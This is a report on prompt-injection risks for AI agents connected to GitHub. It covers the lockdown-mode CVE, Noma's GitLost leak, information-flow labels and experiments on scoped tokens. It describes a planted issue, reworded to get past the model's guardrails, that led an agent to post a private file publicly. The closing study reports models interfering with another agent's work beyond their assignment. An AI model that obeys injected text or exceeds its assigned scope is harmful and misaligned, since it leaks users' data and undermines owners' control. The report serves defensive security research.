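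A second fault did receive a CVE entry. NVD's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026), published by the US National Vulnerability Database on 26 June, describes a flaw in servers that handle several users over the web with lockdown mode on. OSV's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), from another public vulnerability database, lists every release from 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 as affected, including 1.0.3, which had corrected the earlier errors.

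Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* reproduces GitHub's advisory, which explains the fault. The server created one shared object to answer questions about trust and gave it the credentials of the first user who connected. It never replaced them. Suppose Ann connects first and Ben later. Ben's agent asks for an issue, and the server fetches it with Ben's token but decides whether its author is safe using Ann's identity and Ann's token. Three things could go wrong:

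- The part of the rule that accepts the viewer's own text accepted Ann's. If Ann had filed an issue in Ben's public repository, Ben's agent would have received it even though Ann had no push access there.
- The server judged whether a repository was private, and who could change it, by what Ann could see. Ben's agent might then receive text that the filter should have withheld.
- If Ann's token expired, every check failed for every user until someone restarted the server.

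The severity score is 6.0 out of 10, or medium. An attacker would need an account on the shared server and favourable timing. A server that one person runs on their own machine was never affected.

GitHub merged the repair on 29 May 2026. In *Lockdown mode*, the description of that change, kerobbi (2026) explains that the server now creates a separate object for each request, tied to the requester's credentials. kerobbi also reports "No auth bypass" and no effect on confidentiality, because each user's calls still ran under their own token. The advisory warns that untrusted text could reach the model. These accounts are compatible if kerobbi means direct access, since nobody could use the flaw to open another user's repository. But a filter against injection can fail even when every token check works, and the May attack also leaked private data without bypassing GitHub's authorization.

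The flaw also resembles Hardy's compiler. A program held authority from several people and used the wrong person's authority for a decision.

Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) shows a limit that remains after both repairs. In August 2026, a blogger without push access to the GitHub MCP server's own public repository used the server to request two issues from it, one apparently written by an outsider and the other, the blogger presumed, by a maintainer. The server refused both requests. Its error messages show that it tried to look up each author's permission level and that GitHub rejected the lookups, apparently because the blogger's token lacked the right to make them. This was the kind of lookup that dsyme had proposed as the solution and had seen automated jobs use successfully. The blogger concluded that lockdown mode suits people protecting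 their own projects, not people browsing other people's.

So the filter's decisions depend on what its token can access. Least privilege has a drawback here, because a server whose token has too little access cannot distinguish a maintainer from a stranger, and it blocks the text to be safe. A project's owner will probably notice when a colleague's issue fails to load. But if the server wrongly accepts a stranger's text, as it could in Ben's case, the agent receives what looks like an ordinary issue, and the user gets no sign that the filter has failed.

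### Checking what the agent writes

On 13 August 2025 GitHub extended push protection, its safeguard against publishing credentials by accident, to the MCP server it hosts. The server scans the text that an agent submits in tool calls to public repositories and blocks the call if it finds a password, key or token. The user can follow a link to allow the call anyway. According to GitHub's documentation, the check is on by default for public repositories, whatever their settings, and also covers private repositories that have GitHub's paid security product.

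The text in the May pull request would have passed the scan, because none of it looked like a credential. Whether a sentence about moving to South America is confidential depends on where it came from, and the scan checks only the text. Invariant's demonstration may also have run the server on the user's own machine, while the August announcement covers only the hosted server.

Push protection would have mattered more if the private files had contained an access key. But it assumes that the key appears in its normal form, and a hijacked agent may change it. GitHub lists other limits, including channels it doesn't scan and anything the model does outside tool calls.

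GitHub is also testing a feature that, in some applications, can open a form when the agent tries to create an issue or a pull request. GitHub's source code shows that an issue isn't created until the user submits the form. GitHub presents the feature as a convenience, not a security measure, but it resembles the private review step that a Hacker News commenter suggested after the May attack. If the agent had put the user's salary in the pull request's description, the user would have seen it in the form. But the guide lists no such form for committing files, which happens before the pull request, and anyone can read a branch in a public repository as soon as it exists.

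## The GitLost leak of July 2026, with a read-only GitHub connection

A form that asks the user to confirm a change helps only when a user is present. GitHub Agentic Workflows, another GitHub product, runs AI agents with nobody watching. Its engineers assumed that an agent would sometimes misbehave, so they gave it a read-only connection to GitHub and no token of its own. In July 2026, Noma Security showed that such an agent could still copy a private file into a public comment.

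### An agent that repository events start

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs in response to events in a repository, such as someone filing an issue or changing the code. Agentic Workflows, which GitHub began previewing in February 2026, puts an AI agent inside such a job. A team describes the work in plain English in a text file. Settings at the top of the file specify the event that starts the agent, the agent's permissions, its model, and the kinds of change it may propose. A GitHub tool then turns the file into an ordinary Actions job.

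Every program in an ordinary Actions job can read the tokens stored on the machine. In GitHub's *Under the hood*, the company's account of the product's security design, its engineers explain that injected text could lead an agent to find a token and publish it. They therefore split each run into stages:

1. The agent runs in a container, an isolated part of the machine that holds no tokens. A firewall blocks its traffic to any address the team hasn't approved.
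2. To read from GitHub, the agent calls GitHub's MCP server, which runs in read-only mode. The calls go through a gateway, a separate program that alone has access to the server's token.
3. To change something, the agent submits a proposal to another MCP server, called safe outputs, which only stores it.
4. After the agent has stopped, fixed rules check each proposal. They allow only the kinds of change that the team listed, up to a set number, and they remove secrets and unwanted links.
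5. A separate job with its own write permission carries out whatever passes.

According to GitHub's FAQ for the product, an AI-based threat-detection step can also run before the write job to look for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code.

Keeping the token in the gateway closes an escape route that read-only mode leaves open on a user's own machine, where an agent might find the token and call GitHub directly. The fixed rules amount to a check on each proposed write w:

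publish(w) = kind(w) ∈ listed kinds and number(w) ≤ limit and clean(text(w))

Here clean(text(w)) means the text has passed the scan. Unlike the `allow` function, this check examines the text, but it still doesn't take the text's source as an input.

### Noma's issue and the public comment

*GitLost*, Noma's 6 July report by its research lead, Sasi Levi, describes a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue to a person. The agent read the issue's title and body and replied with a comment. It could also read the organization's other repositories, including private ones. Levi used a public repository named poc and a private one named testlocal.

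The planted issue looked like a sales executive's note after a customer meeting. Its ordinary requests included a question about the README files in both repositories. The agent treated the note as its task, read both files through GitHub's MCP server, and proposed a comment containing them. The write job posted the comment publicly. Levi tried several versions of the issue, and a rewording got the request past the model's guardrails.

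The stolen README held only a title and a line about a developer's test, according to MCP Directory's article *GitLost*. Noma chose that file, but the agent could have fetched others that the token covered.

Noma calls the attacker "unauthenticated", which is slightly imprecise because GitHub requires an account to open an issue. In this workflow, the issue also had to be assigned before the agent would start. Levi writes that a GitHub automation assigned it, while MCP Directory reports that the researchers did. The assignment step matters less if, as Levi says, the attack worked the same way with other triggers, because a workflow that runs as soon as an issue is opened can be attacked without anyone inside the organization acting.

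Noma seems to have run the attack more than once. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) mentions a third repository in the same run, a public one with no README, but the issue that MCP Directory reproduces covers only two. Levi, like Invariant, gives no success rate.

Most of the product's defences did what GitHub had designed them to do:

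| Defence | What it is meant to stop | Why the README still got out |
|---|---|---|
| No tokens in the agent's container | Theft of credentials | The agent needed only the gateway, which made the request for it |
| Read-only GitHub server | Changes to a repository | The attacker wanted to read a file |
| Firewall | Traffic to unapproved addresses | The comment went to GitHub |
| Limits on the kind and number of writes | Spam and unexpected changes | The team had allowed one comment |
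| Removal of secrets and links | Published passwords and harmful addresses | The README was ordinary text |
| Threat detection | Output that an AI check considers dangerous | The check let the comment through |

The last row comes from MCP Directory, which reports that threat detection was running and blames it for the failure. Levi's description better fits a failure of the agent's own refusals, since he writes that the model reframed its answer instead of refusing. Either way, the only parts of the system that might have recognized the request as suspicious relied on a model's judgement.

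GitHub logs each tool call at the gateway, whereas ShadowLeak's victims had no record of what the agent sent. A team could therefore search the logs for runs in which a public issue triggered an agent that then read a private repository. MCP Directory recommends an alert for this pattern, though the write job may post the comment before anyone reads the alert.

### Which model ran, and whose token it used

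Levi writes only that Agentic Workflows can run on Claude or GitHub Copilot. MCP Directory quotes the settings file from Noma's public test repository, which specifies Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The same file lets the job read contents, issues and pull requests in its own repository, which would not have given it access to testlocal. GitHub says in its FAQ that a workflow can read other repositories if its authors supply a personal access token covering them, so the private access almost certainly came from a token that Noma's researchers had made and added. Several developers who commented on the test issue assumed the same, and one told the researchers that they themselves had scoped the token to private repositories.

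The configuration turns on the MCP server's read-only mode, which doesn't change the token's own permissions. MCP Directory infers from the configuration that the token was read-only, but nobody outside Noma can tell from this setting whether the token could also write. Whether it could made no difference to the leak, because the agent could use the token only through the server.

The run therefore used two sets of permissions, one for the MCP server to read testlocal and one for the write job to comment in poc. Each was narrow in a different way, and the agent held neither. Text from testlocal still reached poc through the agent's context, as it would have in May 2025 if the session had used two tokens.

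### Whether Noma attacked its own mistake

On the test issue and on Hacker News, developers objected that the researchers had themselves granted the access they exploited. ylemkimon pointed out that GitHub's documentation already tells authors to give a workflow access to as few repositories as possible, and argued that an overly broad token is not a vulnerability and that GitHub cannot prevent people from creating one. jakewins compared the set-up to giving an automated job access to secrets and then running it on code that strangers submit.

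The critics are right about this workflow, which only had to answer issues in poc and could have done so with the job's own permissions. The researchers' configuration is harder to defend than that of Invariant's user, who would have needed extra effort to get a narrow token. Agentic Workflows gives narrow access by default, and somebody has to add the broader token.

MCP Directory gives the usual answer, that a demonstration has to create the condition it demonstrates. It says the useful question is how many organizations have connected a broad credential to an agent that reacts to public issues, and it bets that the number is "more than zero". That is surely true but gives little idea of how common the problem is.

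GitHub's FAQ explains how to add the token and refers readers to a pattern for coordinating work across repositories. Some organizations will have a good reason to use it, for instance when users report faults in a public tool that come from a private library. An agent that investigates and answers those reports needs to read the private repository and write to the public one, so a narrower scope would not work. Levi, quoted in *GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos*, stresses that the agent can read repositories the attacker cannot open, while the attacker only needs to be able to file a public issue. This is the confused deputy problem again, except that nobody is using the agent when the attacker's request arrives.

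The claim that GitHub could do nothing is also weaker here. In May 2025 the agent ran in Anthropic's app, and GitHub saw only valid requests. In Agentic Workflows, GitHub supplies the server that reads, the gateway and the job that writes, so it can, without another company's cooperation, see that a run has fetched a private file and is about to publish a comment.

A Hacker News commenter, sevenzero, suggested giving an agent no permissions that the person talking to it lacks. An agent answering a stranger's issue could then read only public repositories. Supabase similarly suggests giving an agent its customer's own rights. But if an employee asks in a public issue how a private library works, an agent with the employee's rights may read the library and publish the answer. A safe rule also has to consider everyone who can read the reply.

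### Integrity filtering and the unknown author

GitHub's filter for Agentic Workflows starts from the author instead. In GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, the company's research group describes a filter that sorts GitHub content into five levels of trust:

- "merged" covers pull requests that the project has accepted and commits on its main branch.
- "approved" covers content from owners, members and collaborators, and everything in private repositories.
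- "unapproved" covers content from outside contributors, including first-time contributors.
- "none" covers anonymous users and newcomers with no history in the project.
- "blocked" covers accounts that a maintainer has banned.

Whoever writes a workflow chooses the lowest level its agent may see. GitHub Next suggests "merged" for an agent that changes code and "unapproved" for one that sorts incoming issues. The gateway removes everything below the chosen level before the agent reads it. Like the MCP server's lockdown mode, the filter ignores a text's wording. GitHub Next says the gateway filters all responses, which should include the lists of issues that lockdown mode missed.

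Maintainers can raise the level of a single issue by adding a chosen label or, if they turn this on, by reacting to it with an emoji. This lets a person vet a stranger's report before the agent sees it. With emoji reactions, though, a maintainer could approve an issue by accident. A thumbs-up on a bug report may only mean that the bug is annoying, and a note as bland as Noma's might well get one.

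According to GitHub's FAQ as of September 2026, public repositories get the "approved" level automatically. That default would have kept a stranger's issue in poc from reaching the agent. But the agent did read Noma's issue, and there are three possible explanations.

One possibility is that the researchers posted the issue from an account with rights in the repository. The filter would then have rated it "approved" and let it through, and the demonstration would not show that a stranger could do the same under the default. Another possibility is that the filter was set to a lower level. The FAQ describes the product two months after Noma's report and may not match the version Levi tested. The configuration that MCP Directory quotes includes the filter, but the run took the level from a variable whose value isn't shown. The remaining possibility is that the issue's text reached the agent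 by another route. The filter covers only what comes through the MCP server and GitHub's command-line tool, and a workflow might place the text directly in the agent's instructions.

Levi writes that the researchers crafted the issue, but his description of the attack does not identify the account that posted it. The headline claim that any outsider could do this is therefore plausible but not fully established for workflows with the default filter. The claim is much better supported for workflows that have to read strangers' issues. For workflows that sort issues or detect spam, GitHub recommends setting the filter level to "none" if the agent needs to see everyone's content, and that setting would have let the planted issue through whoever had written it.

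### The rules for reading and writing labelled data

Integrity is one half of decentralized information-flow control, the older security model on which GitHub Next built the filter. In this model, every program and piece of data has information-flow labels that mark how secret or how trustworthy it is. A small program called a reference monitor checks the labels before any data moves.

Each label is a set of tags. A secrecy label records where data came from, so a file from a private repository carries a tag naming that repository. An integrity label records how far people have vouched for the data. If S(x) is the secrecy label of x and I(x) its integrity label, the rules are:

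read(agent, item) is allowed if S(item) ⊆ S(agent) and I(item) ⊇ I(agent)

write(agent, place) is allowed if S(agent) ⊆ S(place) and I(place) ⊆ I(agent)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand one, and ⊇ means the reverse. The agent can read an item only if it has clearance for every secrecy tag on the item and the item is at least as trustworthy as the agent's minimum. It can write to a place only if that place's secrecy label includes every secrecy tag the agent carries, which keeps private data from reaching a wider audience. The integrity half of the write rule stops an agent that accepts untrusted text from writing to a place that requires more trust than the agent has.

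That last condition closes a gap in lockdown mode, which would treat injected text as trusted once the agent had repeated it under its user's name. With integrity labels on writes, an agent that accepts strangers' text can't produce output that counts as approved.

The monitor compares sets of tags without interpreting them. A separate component for each service, called a guard, assigns the tags. For example, GitHub's guard tags a review comment from a collaborator as "approved". Supporting another service such as Jira would require a new guard, but the rules would stay the same.

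### The leak, label by label

Suppose a workflow in poc has the default level "approved" and permission to read testlocal. The labels below are an illustration in which each level of trust includes the tags of the levels beneath it:

- S(agent) = {testlocal} and I(agent) = {unapproved, approved}
- A stranger's issue in poc has no tags of either kind, so both its labels are {}.
- An issue from a member of the project has S = {} and I = {unapproved, approved}.
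- The README in testlocal has S = {testlocal} and I = {unapproved, approved, merged}.
- The public comment thread has S = {} and I = {}, because anyone can read it and anyone can add to it.

| Step | Secrecy check | Integrity check | What the rules allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a stranger's issue | {} ⊆ {testlocal} holds | {} ⊇ {unapproved, approved} fails | The filter removes the issue and the attack ends |
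| Read a member's issue with the same text | {} ⊆ {testlocal} holds | {unapproved, approved} ⊇ {unapproved, approved} holds | The agent reads the issue |
| Read the README in testlocal | {testlocal} ⊆ {testlocal} holds | {unapproved, approved, merged} ⊇ {unapproved, approved} holds | The agent reads the file |
| Comment in the public thread | {testlocal} ⊆ {} fails | {} ⊆ {unapproved, approved} holds | The monitor refuses the comment |

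If the team lowers the level to "none", I(agent) becomes {} and the stranger's issue reaches the agent, but the comment still fails its secrecy check. The secrecy rule would therefore have stopped the leak under all three explanations of how the issue reached the agent, whatever wording the researchers had chosen.

The monitor did not apply that rule. GitHub's own researchers had described this gap before Noma published an attack that exploited it. In the post on integrity filtering, which was online by June 2026, GitHub Next wrote that the system "currently tracks (but does not control) secrecy flows" and listed leaks across repositories among the things that integrity filtering cannot prevent.

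The configuration from Noma's test also suggests this. MCP Directory found that the safe-outputs server had a write policy whose list of accepted values was a single asterisk, which allows anything. MCP Directory interprets the list as applying to the comment's content. If it applies to secrecy tags instead, as the label model would suggest, then the check existed and accepted every tag.

A setting that limits what the agent can read could have helped even without secrecy labels. It can restrict the agent to named repositories or to public ones only, in addition to the token's own limits. In Noma's run, the setting's value again came from a variable, and it must have included testlocal, or the filter would have blocked the read. An organization that needs a broad token for one workflow can use this setting to keep another workflow's agent out of its private repositories.

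### What it would cost to enforce secrecy

The strict reading of the rules would make some workflows useless. GitHub Next says an agent must already carry a repository's tag before it can read that repository. The agent in the example therefore starts with {testlocal}, so it could never comment in the public thread, even if it had read nothing private.

An alternative is to let the label grow. The agent starts with an empty secrecy label and gains tags as it reads:

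S₀ = {} and Sⱼ = Sⱼ₋₁ ∪ S(result of call j)

An agent that answered a question from poc's own files would still have an empty label when it commented, so the comment would be allowed. An agent that had opened testlocal would keep testlocal's tag for the rest of the run. A server could instead keep this session history as a single yes-or-no value, but the tags are more detailed and can distinguish between private repositories. An agent that had read testlocal could therefore write there but not in another private repository with different readers.

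The label rule treats everything the agent writes after a private read as possibly dependent on that read, without checking whether the text came from a private file. This assumption is safe but often wrong. If an agent opened a private file, found nothing relevant and then thanked a user for a bug report, the rule would refuse the comment. A stranger could deliberately trigger such refusals by asking about private matters, which would be a nuisance but would leak very little.

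The tags describe where data came from, not how sensitive it is. The README in testlocal contained nothing sensitive, yet it would carry the same tag as a file of customer records. If an employee has already pasted private text into a public issue, the guard will attach no secrecy tag to that text because the issue is public.

Some private reads should lead to a public reply, as when a maintainer wants users to know that a fault in the private library has been fixed. Someone then needs the authority to release the data. GitHub already lets teams require a reviewer's approval before the write job runs, and the agent can't influence that step. A team could use labels to decide which comments need review, so that the reviewer sees only the few that followed a private read. A busy project might still find these delays too frequent.

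### GitHub's response

According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma proposed a note in GitHub's documentation warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, rather than a change to the code. GitHub, which knew that Noma would publish, had not added the note when the article appeared and did not answer questions from The Register, a technology news site. MCP Directory found no CVE entry or fix, so there is about as little public record of GitHub's reaction as there was after Invariant's report. SiliconANGLE lists broader advice from Noma, including narrow permissions and limits on what an agent may post publicly. Noma sells access controls for agents, but neither measure requires its product.

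A setting named private-to-public-flows was also proposed in July 2026. Its name describes the check that was missing in GitLost. Two months later, the defences listed in GitHub's FAQ were still the read-only agent, the approved-write job, threat detection, the firewall and integrity filtering of what the agent reads. Threat detection might catch a leak like Noma's if it recognized one, but none of these defences compares where a comment's text came from with who can read the comment.

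GitHub's MCP server now also has code that adds information-flow labels to the results it returns. These labels could be more reliable than a guard's, because the server has just fetched the data and can check whether the repository is private. They could also help agents outside Agentic Workflows, such as the one in Invariant's demonstration. To prevent a leak, the software that runs the agent would have to keep the label with the data while it is in the model's context, and refuse a write when the label doesn't match the destination.

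GitHub Next says it intends to enforce secrecy and extend the rules to other services, so that an agent that has read a private Slack channel cannot repeat its contents in a public issue. Each added service would need a guard that labels its data correctly. The right label is much harder to determine in a mailbox, where one message may be an advertisement and the next a contract, than in a repository that is either public or private.

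## Experiments that measure how much harm scopes contain

The demonstrations described so far show that attacks can work, but most come without a count of failed attempts. Measuring how much harm a scope contains requires running many attacks and changing only the token. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, did this with five small models. No harmful request got past a scoped token, but that result depends heavily on which requests counted as harmful.

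### Compromise and harmful execution

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize a file, and text inside the file leads the model to request the file's deletion. The file still exists until the service acts on the request. Hagverdiyev calls the model's choice to request deletion a compromise and the completed deletion a harmful execution. Evaluations often combine the two in a single attack success rate, so a low rate could mean that the model ignored the injected text, that the service refused the request, or that the call failed for an unrelated reason.

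A request q consists of an action, a resource and arguments, which are the remaining details, such as an amount or the text of a message. For a task t and a kind of token p, the definitions amount to:

compromised(q, t) = 1 if (action, resource) ∉ permitted(t), otherwise 0

harmful(q, p, t) = compromised(q, t) × executed(q, p)

Here permitted(t) is a list of the action and resource pairs that the task needs, and executed(q, p) is 1 if the service carries out the request. Changing the token can change executed(q, p) but not permitted(t).

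*When Tool Outputs Become Commands (2026)* also defines injected text as having a security consequence only when the resulting call is executed, however much the text influenced the model. This definition suits tools that delete files or move money, but it leaves out cases where an agent calls no tool and gives its user a false answer.

### One request, four conditions

A model may choose differently each time it runs. If each token gets a fresh run, the broad token may receive a deletion and the scoped token a harmless read, and the comparison then mixes chance with the effect of the token. Hagverdiyev avoids this with a method called paired replay:

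1. The model sees the user's task and the available tools, and requests the material it needs.
2. It receives that material, which includes the injected text, and chooses its next request.
3. The test software freezes the action, resource and arguments of that request. It submits the same request under four conditions, restoring the service to the same state each time.
4. If the service refuses, the model sees the refusal and makes one more decision. These later decisions differ between conditions, so the paired comparison leaves them out.

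The first condition is a broad token, which is genuine and unexpired but has no limits on actions or resources. The second is a scoped token that lists what the task permits. The third adds proof of possession to the scoped token. In the fourth, a separate program, Open Policy Agent, checks the request and refuses it if anything is missing or malformed.

The experiment used 128 handwritten scenarios, 32 each for files, calendars, mail and payments. The attacks were meant to destroy data, disclose it, cause an outside effect such as sending a message, or gain more authority. Each scenario had its own allowlist. Two passes by the model Claude gave the same permissions for every task but different answers about the harmful action in 24 scenarios. A third pass settled those, and a person outside the project confirmed all 24 and a sample of 16 others.

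Each model went through every attacked scenario ten times. The table counts usable decisions made after the model had read the injected text.

| Model | Usable decisions | Compromised requests | Harmful executions, broad token | Harmful executions, each scoped condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1,280 | 636 | 454 (35.5%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,280 | 522 | 484 (37.8%) | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1,267 | 629 | 465 (36.7%) | 0 |
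| Mistral 7B | 1,277 | 154 | 133 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,270 | 113 | 113 (8.9%) | 0 |

The models made 2,054 compromised requests, and the broad token let 1,649 of them through. The other 405 failed even though no scope blocked them. In one, Llama 3.1 requested a calendar by a name that did not exist. The injected text had told it to share the calendar with an outsider, so the request did not help the attacker and may have been a mistake. The count of compromised requests therefore includes more than obeyed injections.

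After a request was refused, Qwen3 continued safely in all 113 cases, but Mistral did so in only about half. A continuation counted as safe if the next request was permitted and succeeded, or if the model called no tool. An agent that gave up without answering therefore counted as safe. The main experiment did not check whether the user got a correct answer.

A smaller extension did check, using AgentDojo, a public test environment with simulated services and its own scoring of tasks and attacks. Llama 3.2 3B attempted three banking tasks and three calendar tasks. With injected text present, AgentDojo flagged a successful attack in 11 of 24 runs under the broad token and in none of 24 under the scoped one. The model completed the user's task in only 5 of those runs under the broad token and 6 under the scoped one. Without injected text, it completed the task in 9 of 24 runs under each token.

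An agent that fails most of its tasks is a poor test of whether scopes preserve usefulness. A third of the 96 runs ended in a malformed request, and in 16 of the 48 injected runs the model never reached the injected text. The difference between the tokens was 58 percentage points with paired replay and 33 with fresh runs, which suggests the figures are unstable.

### Why the scoped result had to be zero

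In the main experiment, a scoped service carries out a request only if its action and resource are on the permitted list. The scorer uses the same list and counts a request as compromised only if its action and resource are not on it. No request can meet both conditions, so only a programming error could have produced a harmful execution under scoping. For the same reason, no scoped condition refused a permitted request.

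Hagverdiyev acknowledges this, calling the zero "expected" and presenting the separation of the two events as the contribution. The figures for the broad token are the informative ones because they show how often small models turn a stranger's text into a completed harmful call when nothing blocks it.

The zero also removes any statistical advantage of paired replay. If X is the outcome under the broad token and Y the outcome under a scoped one, pairing helps when X and Y vary together. Here Y is always 0, so Var(X − Y) = Var(X) whether or not the runs are paired. Proof of possession and the external policy engine added no measurable benefit, since nobody stole a token in this experiment and all three scoped conditions enforced the same limits.

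The result is still consistent with the case for narrow scopes, which hold even when the model is hijacked, but few services support permission lists as detailed as the ones in this experiment. In one scenario, the task allowed the model to read an inventory file, injected text led it to request a payroll file, and the scoped service refused. If both files were in one GitHub repository, a fine-grained token that allowed the first read would also allow the second.

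### A permitted request with a harmful argument

The scoring misses harm done through permitted actions, as a made-up example shows. A user asks an agent to read a supplier's email and send a summary to Ben in accounts. The permitted list has two entries, reading that email and sending mail to Ben. An attacker has planted text in the email that leads the agent to give the attacker's bank details in the summary as the supplier's new account.

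| The agent's request | On the list? | Scoped service | Compromised | Harmful execution | Safe continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send Ben an accurate summary | Yes | Sends it | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Send Ben a summary with the attacker's bank details | Yes | Sends it | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Send the summary to the attacker | No | Refuses | 1 | 0 | Depends on the next decision |

The first two requests get identical scores, although Ben may pay the attacker after receiving the second. Under the broad token, the second would also score 0 for harm. The study would therefore classify the agent as safe and show no difference between the tokens.

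*ToolFence (2026)* calls this within-tool hijacking, meaning that an allowed tool receives an argument the attacker chose. Hagverdiyev acknowledges that the study doesn't cover argument substitution and leaves it to other work, such as the AuthBench experiments with altered operands. The five models made 2,463 permitted requests after reading injected text, but the study did not check whether the contents of those requests served the user. Probably few of them were harmful, since the planned attacks all targeted something off the list, but the study can't confirm that.

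A static scope also doesn't stop an agent from repeating an allowed action, because a list of actions and resources can't limit how many times each action happens. In an early pilot, an agent made a legitimate payment twice, and its static scope allowed both payments. A later pilot added a rule that counted payments, but no agent reached the limit, so the pilot gave no evidence that the rule helps.

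### Experiments that score the effect instead of the list

Two other 2026 experiments decide whether harm occurred without consulting the permissions. Their scopes do not score zero.

In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) had a coding agent repair small Python projects. The lead agent, or orchestrator, had one sub-agent run the tests and another edit the code. Injected text in the project contained an instruction to take an ordinary-looking action that the repair did not need, such as writing a project file. That action left a marker on disk, and the researchers counted a run as attacked if they found it. They ran each of four conditions 75 times with one model, qwen3.5-flash.

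With no limits on the agent, the injected action succeeded in 47 of 75 runs. A policy fitted to the task reduced this only to 33. Software wrote that policy before any agent read the project's files. The repair requires permission to edit source files and run commands, which also allowed many of the injected actions. Parts of the policy may also have been looser than what a careful person would write, because software wrote it.

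Successful attacks fell to 3 of 75 runs when each sub-agent received only the permissions for its own step. The sub-agent that read the poisoned test output could run tests but not edit code. The model still proposed the injected action in 34 runs, so nearly all the improvement came from blocking actions the model had already been tricked into proposing. The agents completed 68 repairs, compared with 72 without limits, and took more than twice as long on average. Bouras and colleagues note that their method doesn't stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs for its own step.

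Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested 13 tasks with 12 tools, including mail, databases and industrial settings. Their scorer judges a call by what it would do, without using the defence's own verdict. They ran 156 attacks for each defence on each of two small Qwen2.5 models. Each cell below gives the share of attacks in which the model proposed the attacker's call, then the share that achieved the attacker's goal.

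| Limit on the agent | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67%, then 66% | 86%, then 86% |
| List of allowed tools | 63%, then 42% | 88%, then 67% |
| Allowed tools with strict checks on arguments | 67%, then 9% | 81%, then 22% |
| Permissions tied to the task, with a rule against leaking confidential data | 64%, then 1% | 84%, then 8% |

The list of allowed tools most closely resembles a scope that names only kinds of action, and most attacks on the larger model still succeeded under it. Tighter limits prevented most of the harm but barely changed how often the models complied with injected instructions.

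All the harm that remained under the tightest limit came from one task. The agent was allowed to write a status report on a pressure reading, and the injected text made it write a false one. For the larger model, the 8% success rate means 12 of the 156 attacks succeeded. If the researchers divided the attacks equally among the 13 tasks, every attack on this task succeeded. No check on the file name or the tool could have prevented the false reports.

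Aljumaily and colleagues warn that their scorer only detects the attacker's exact phrase, so it misses false reports that are worded differently. They also caution against drawing conclusions about frontier models from their results. In a separate simulation, they rate severity by tool, so writing any file scores 3 out of 10 regardless of its contents. A false pressure report on an oil platform could deserve a much higher score, and they suggest that operators adjust the severity setting.

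### Agent frameworks that check only the tool's name

The studies above supply a permission check. Mellafe Zuvic audited the source code of three sets of software for building agents to see whether developers get one by default: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. The audit looked for a fixed check that examines the values in each call and refuses the call if anything goes wrong.

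By default, LangChain and LlamaIndex confirm that the requested tool exists and usually that its arguments have the right format, then run it. Stripe's toolkit also limits the kinds of action and relies on the scope of the developer's key, but within those limits it passes on whatever amount and customer the model chooses. All three therefore use the developer's authority to act on values that injected text may have supplied, which is the confused deputy problem.

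Mellafe Zuvic wrote a fixed model output with a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change in a simulated shop. ScopeGate, a program Mellafe Zuvic built to check each call, refused the identical call because the account was not on a list the operator had written beforehand. ScopeGate checks certain arguments against such lists, caps payments, and requires an identifier that prevents accidental repeats.

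ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get past it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorized calls from another model that adjusted its attempts after each refusal, and it allowed all 10 legitimate calls. The prepared attempts had exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which accepted a payment whose amount was not a number. The tests were small and were run by the program's own author. The audit doesn't claim a vulnerability in any of the frameworks, whose documentation leaves this kind of check to developers.

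In the payout example, whether the call counts as compromised under Hagverdiyev's definitions depends on what is treated as the resource. If the resource is the account number, the call counts as compromised because the attacker's account is not on the list. If the resource is the shop's payout settings and the account number is an argument, the same call is permitted. ScopeGate succeeds by moving the account number into the part that can be checked against a list. This works for accounts and customers, but not for the summary to Ben, because nobody can list every acceptable sentence.

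The same paper also suggests that better attacks would raise Hagverdiyev's rates of compromise. Rewriting a crude injection to look like a necessary step in the user's task raised attempts by Mistral Large from 3% to 46%, and by GLM-4.7 from 28% to 100%. Hagverdiyev describes the attacks in the paired-replay study as simple.

Dantuluri and Sundi reached a similar conclusion about an overlapping set of frameworks. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. All three frameworks executed out-of-scope calls or had nothing built in to prevent them. Dantuluri and Sundi's own permission broker narrows authority whenever one agent delegates to another. Across 2,000 random scenarios, a hijacked sub-agent could reach all 8,100 available actions with a shared broad token, but only 1.5 on average through the broker. The experiment had no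 live model and did not test what an attacker could do with the remaining actions, which are the ones the sub-agent's task needs.

### When the assignment is narrower than the permission

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) tests agents without a prompt injection attack, so any harm comes from the agents' own choices. Two agents running on the same model share a software release system or a queue of security incidents. Each has a written assignment, but the platform permits either to act on the other's work. A violation is an action that the platform permits but that falls outside the agent's assignment and changes the other agent's work.

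In the main test, Kanchi varied whether the agents competed, whether the list of possible actions included interfering with the other agent, and whether the list stated the benefit of interfering. Three models each ran 52 episodes in each of the eight combinations. None interfered when the list omitted interference, even though the tool for it was still available. With all three factors present, GLM-5 interfered in 18 of 52 episodes, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all 52.

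Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, did better and never interfered in 100 episodes combined. The reason they usually gave was that interfering would harm the other agent. They seldom cited their assignment as a reason, so they might still take an unassigned action that looks harmless.

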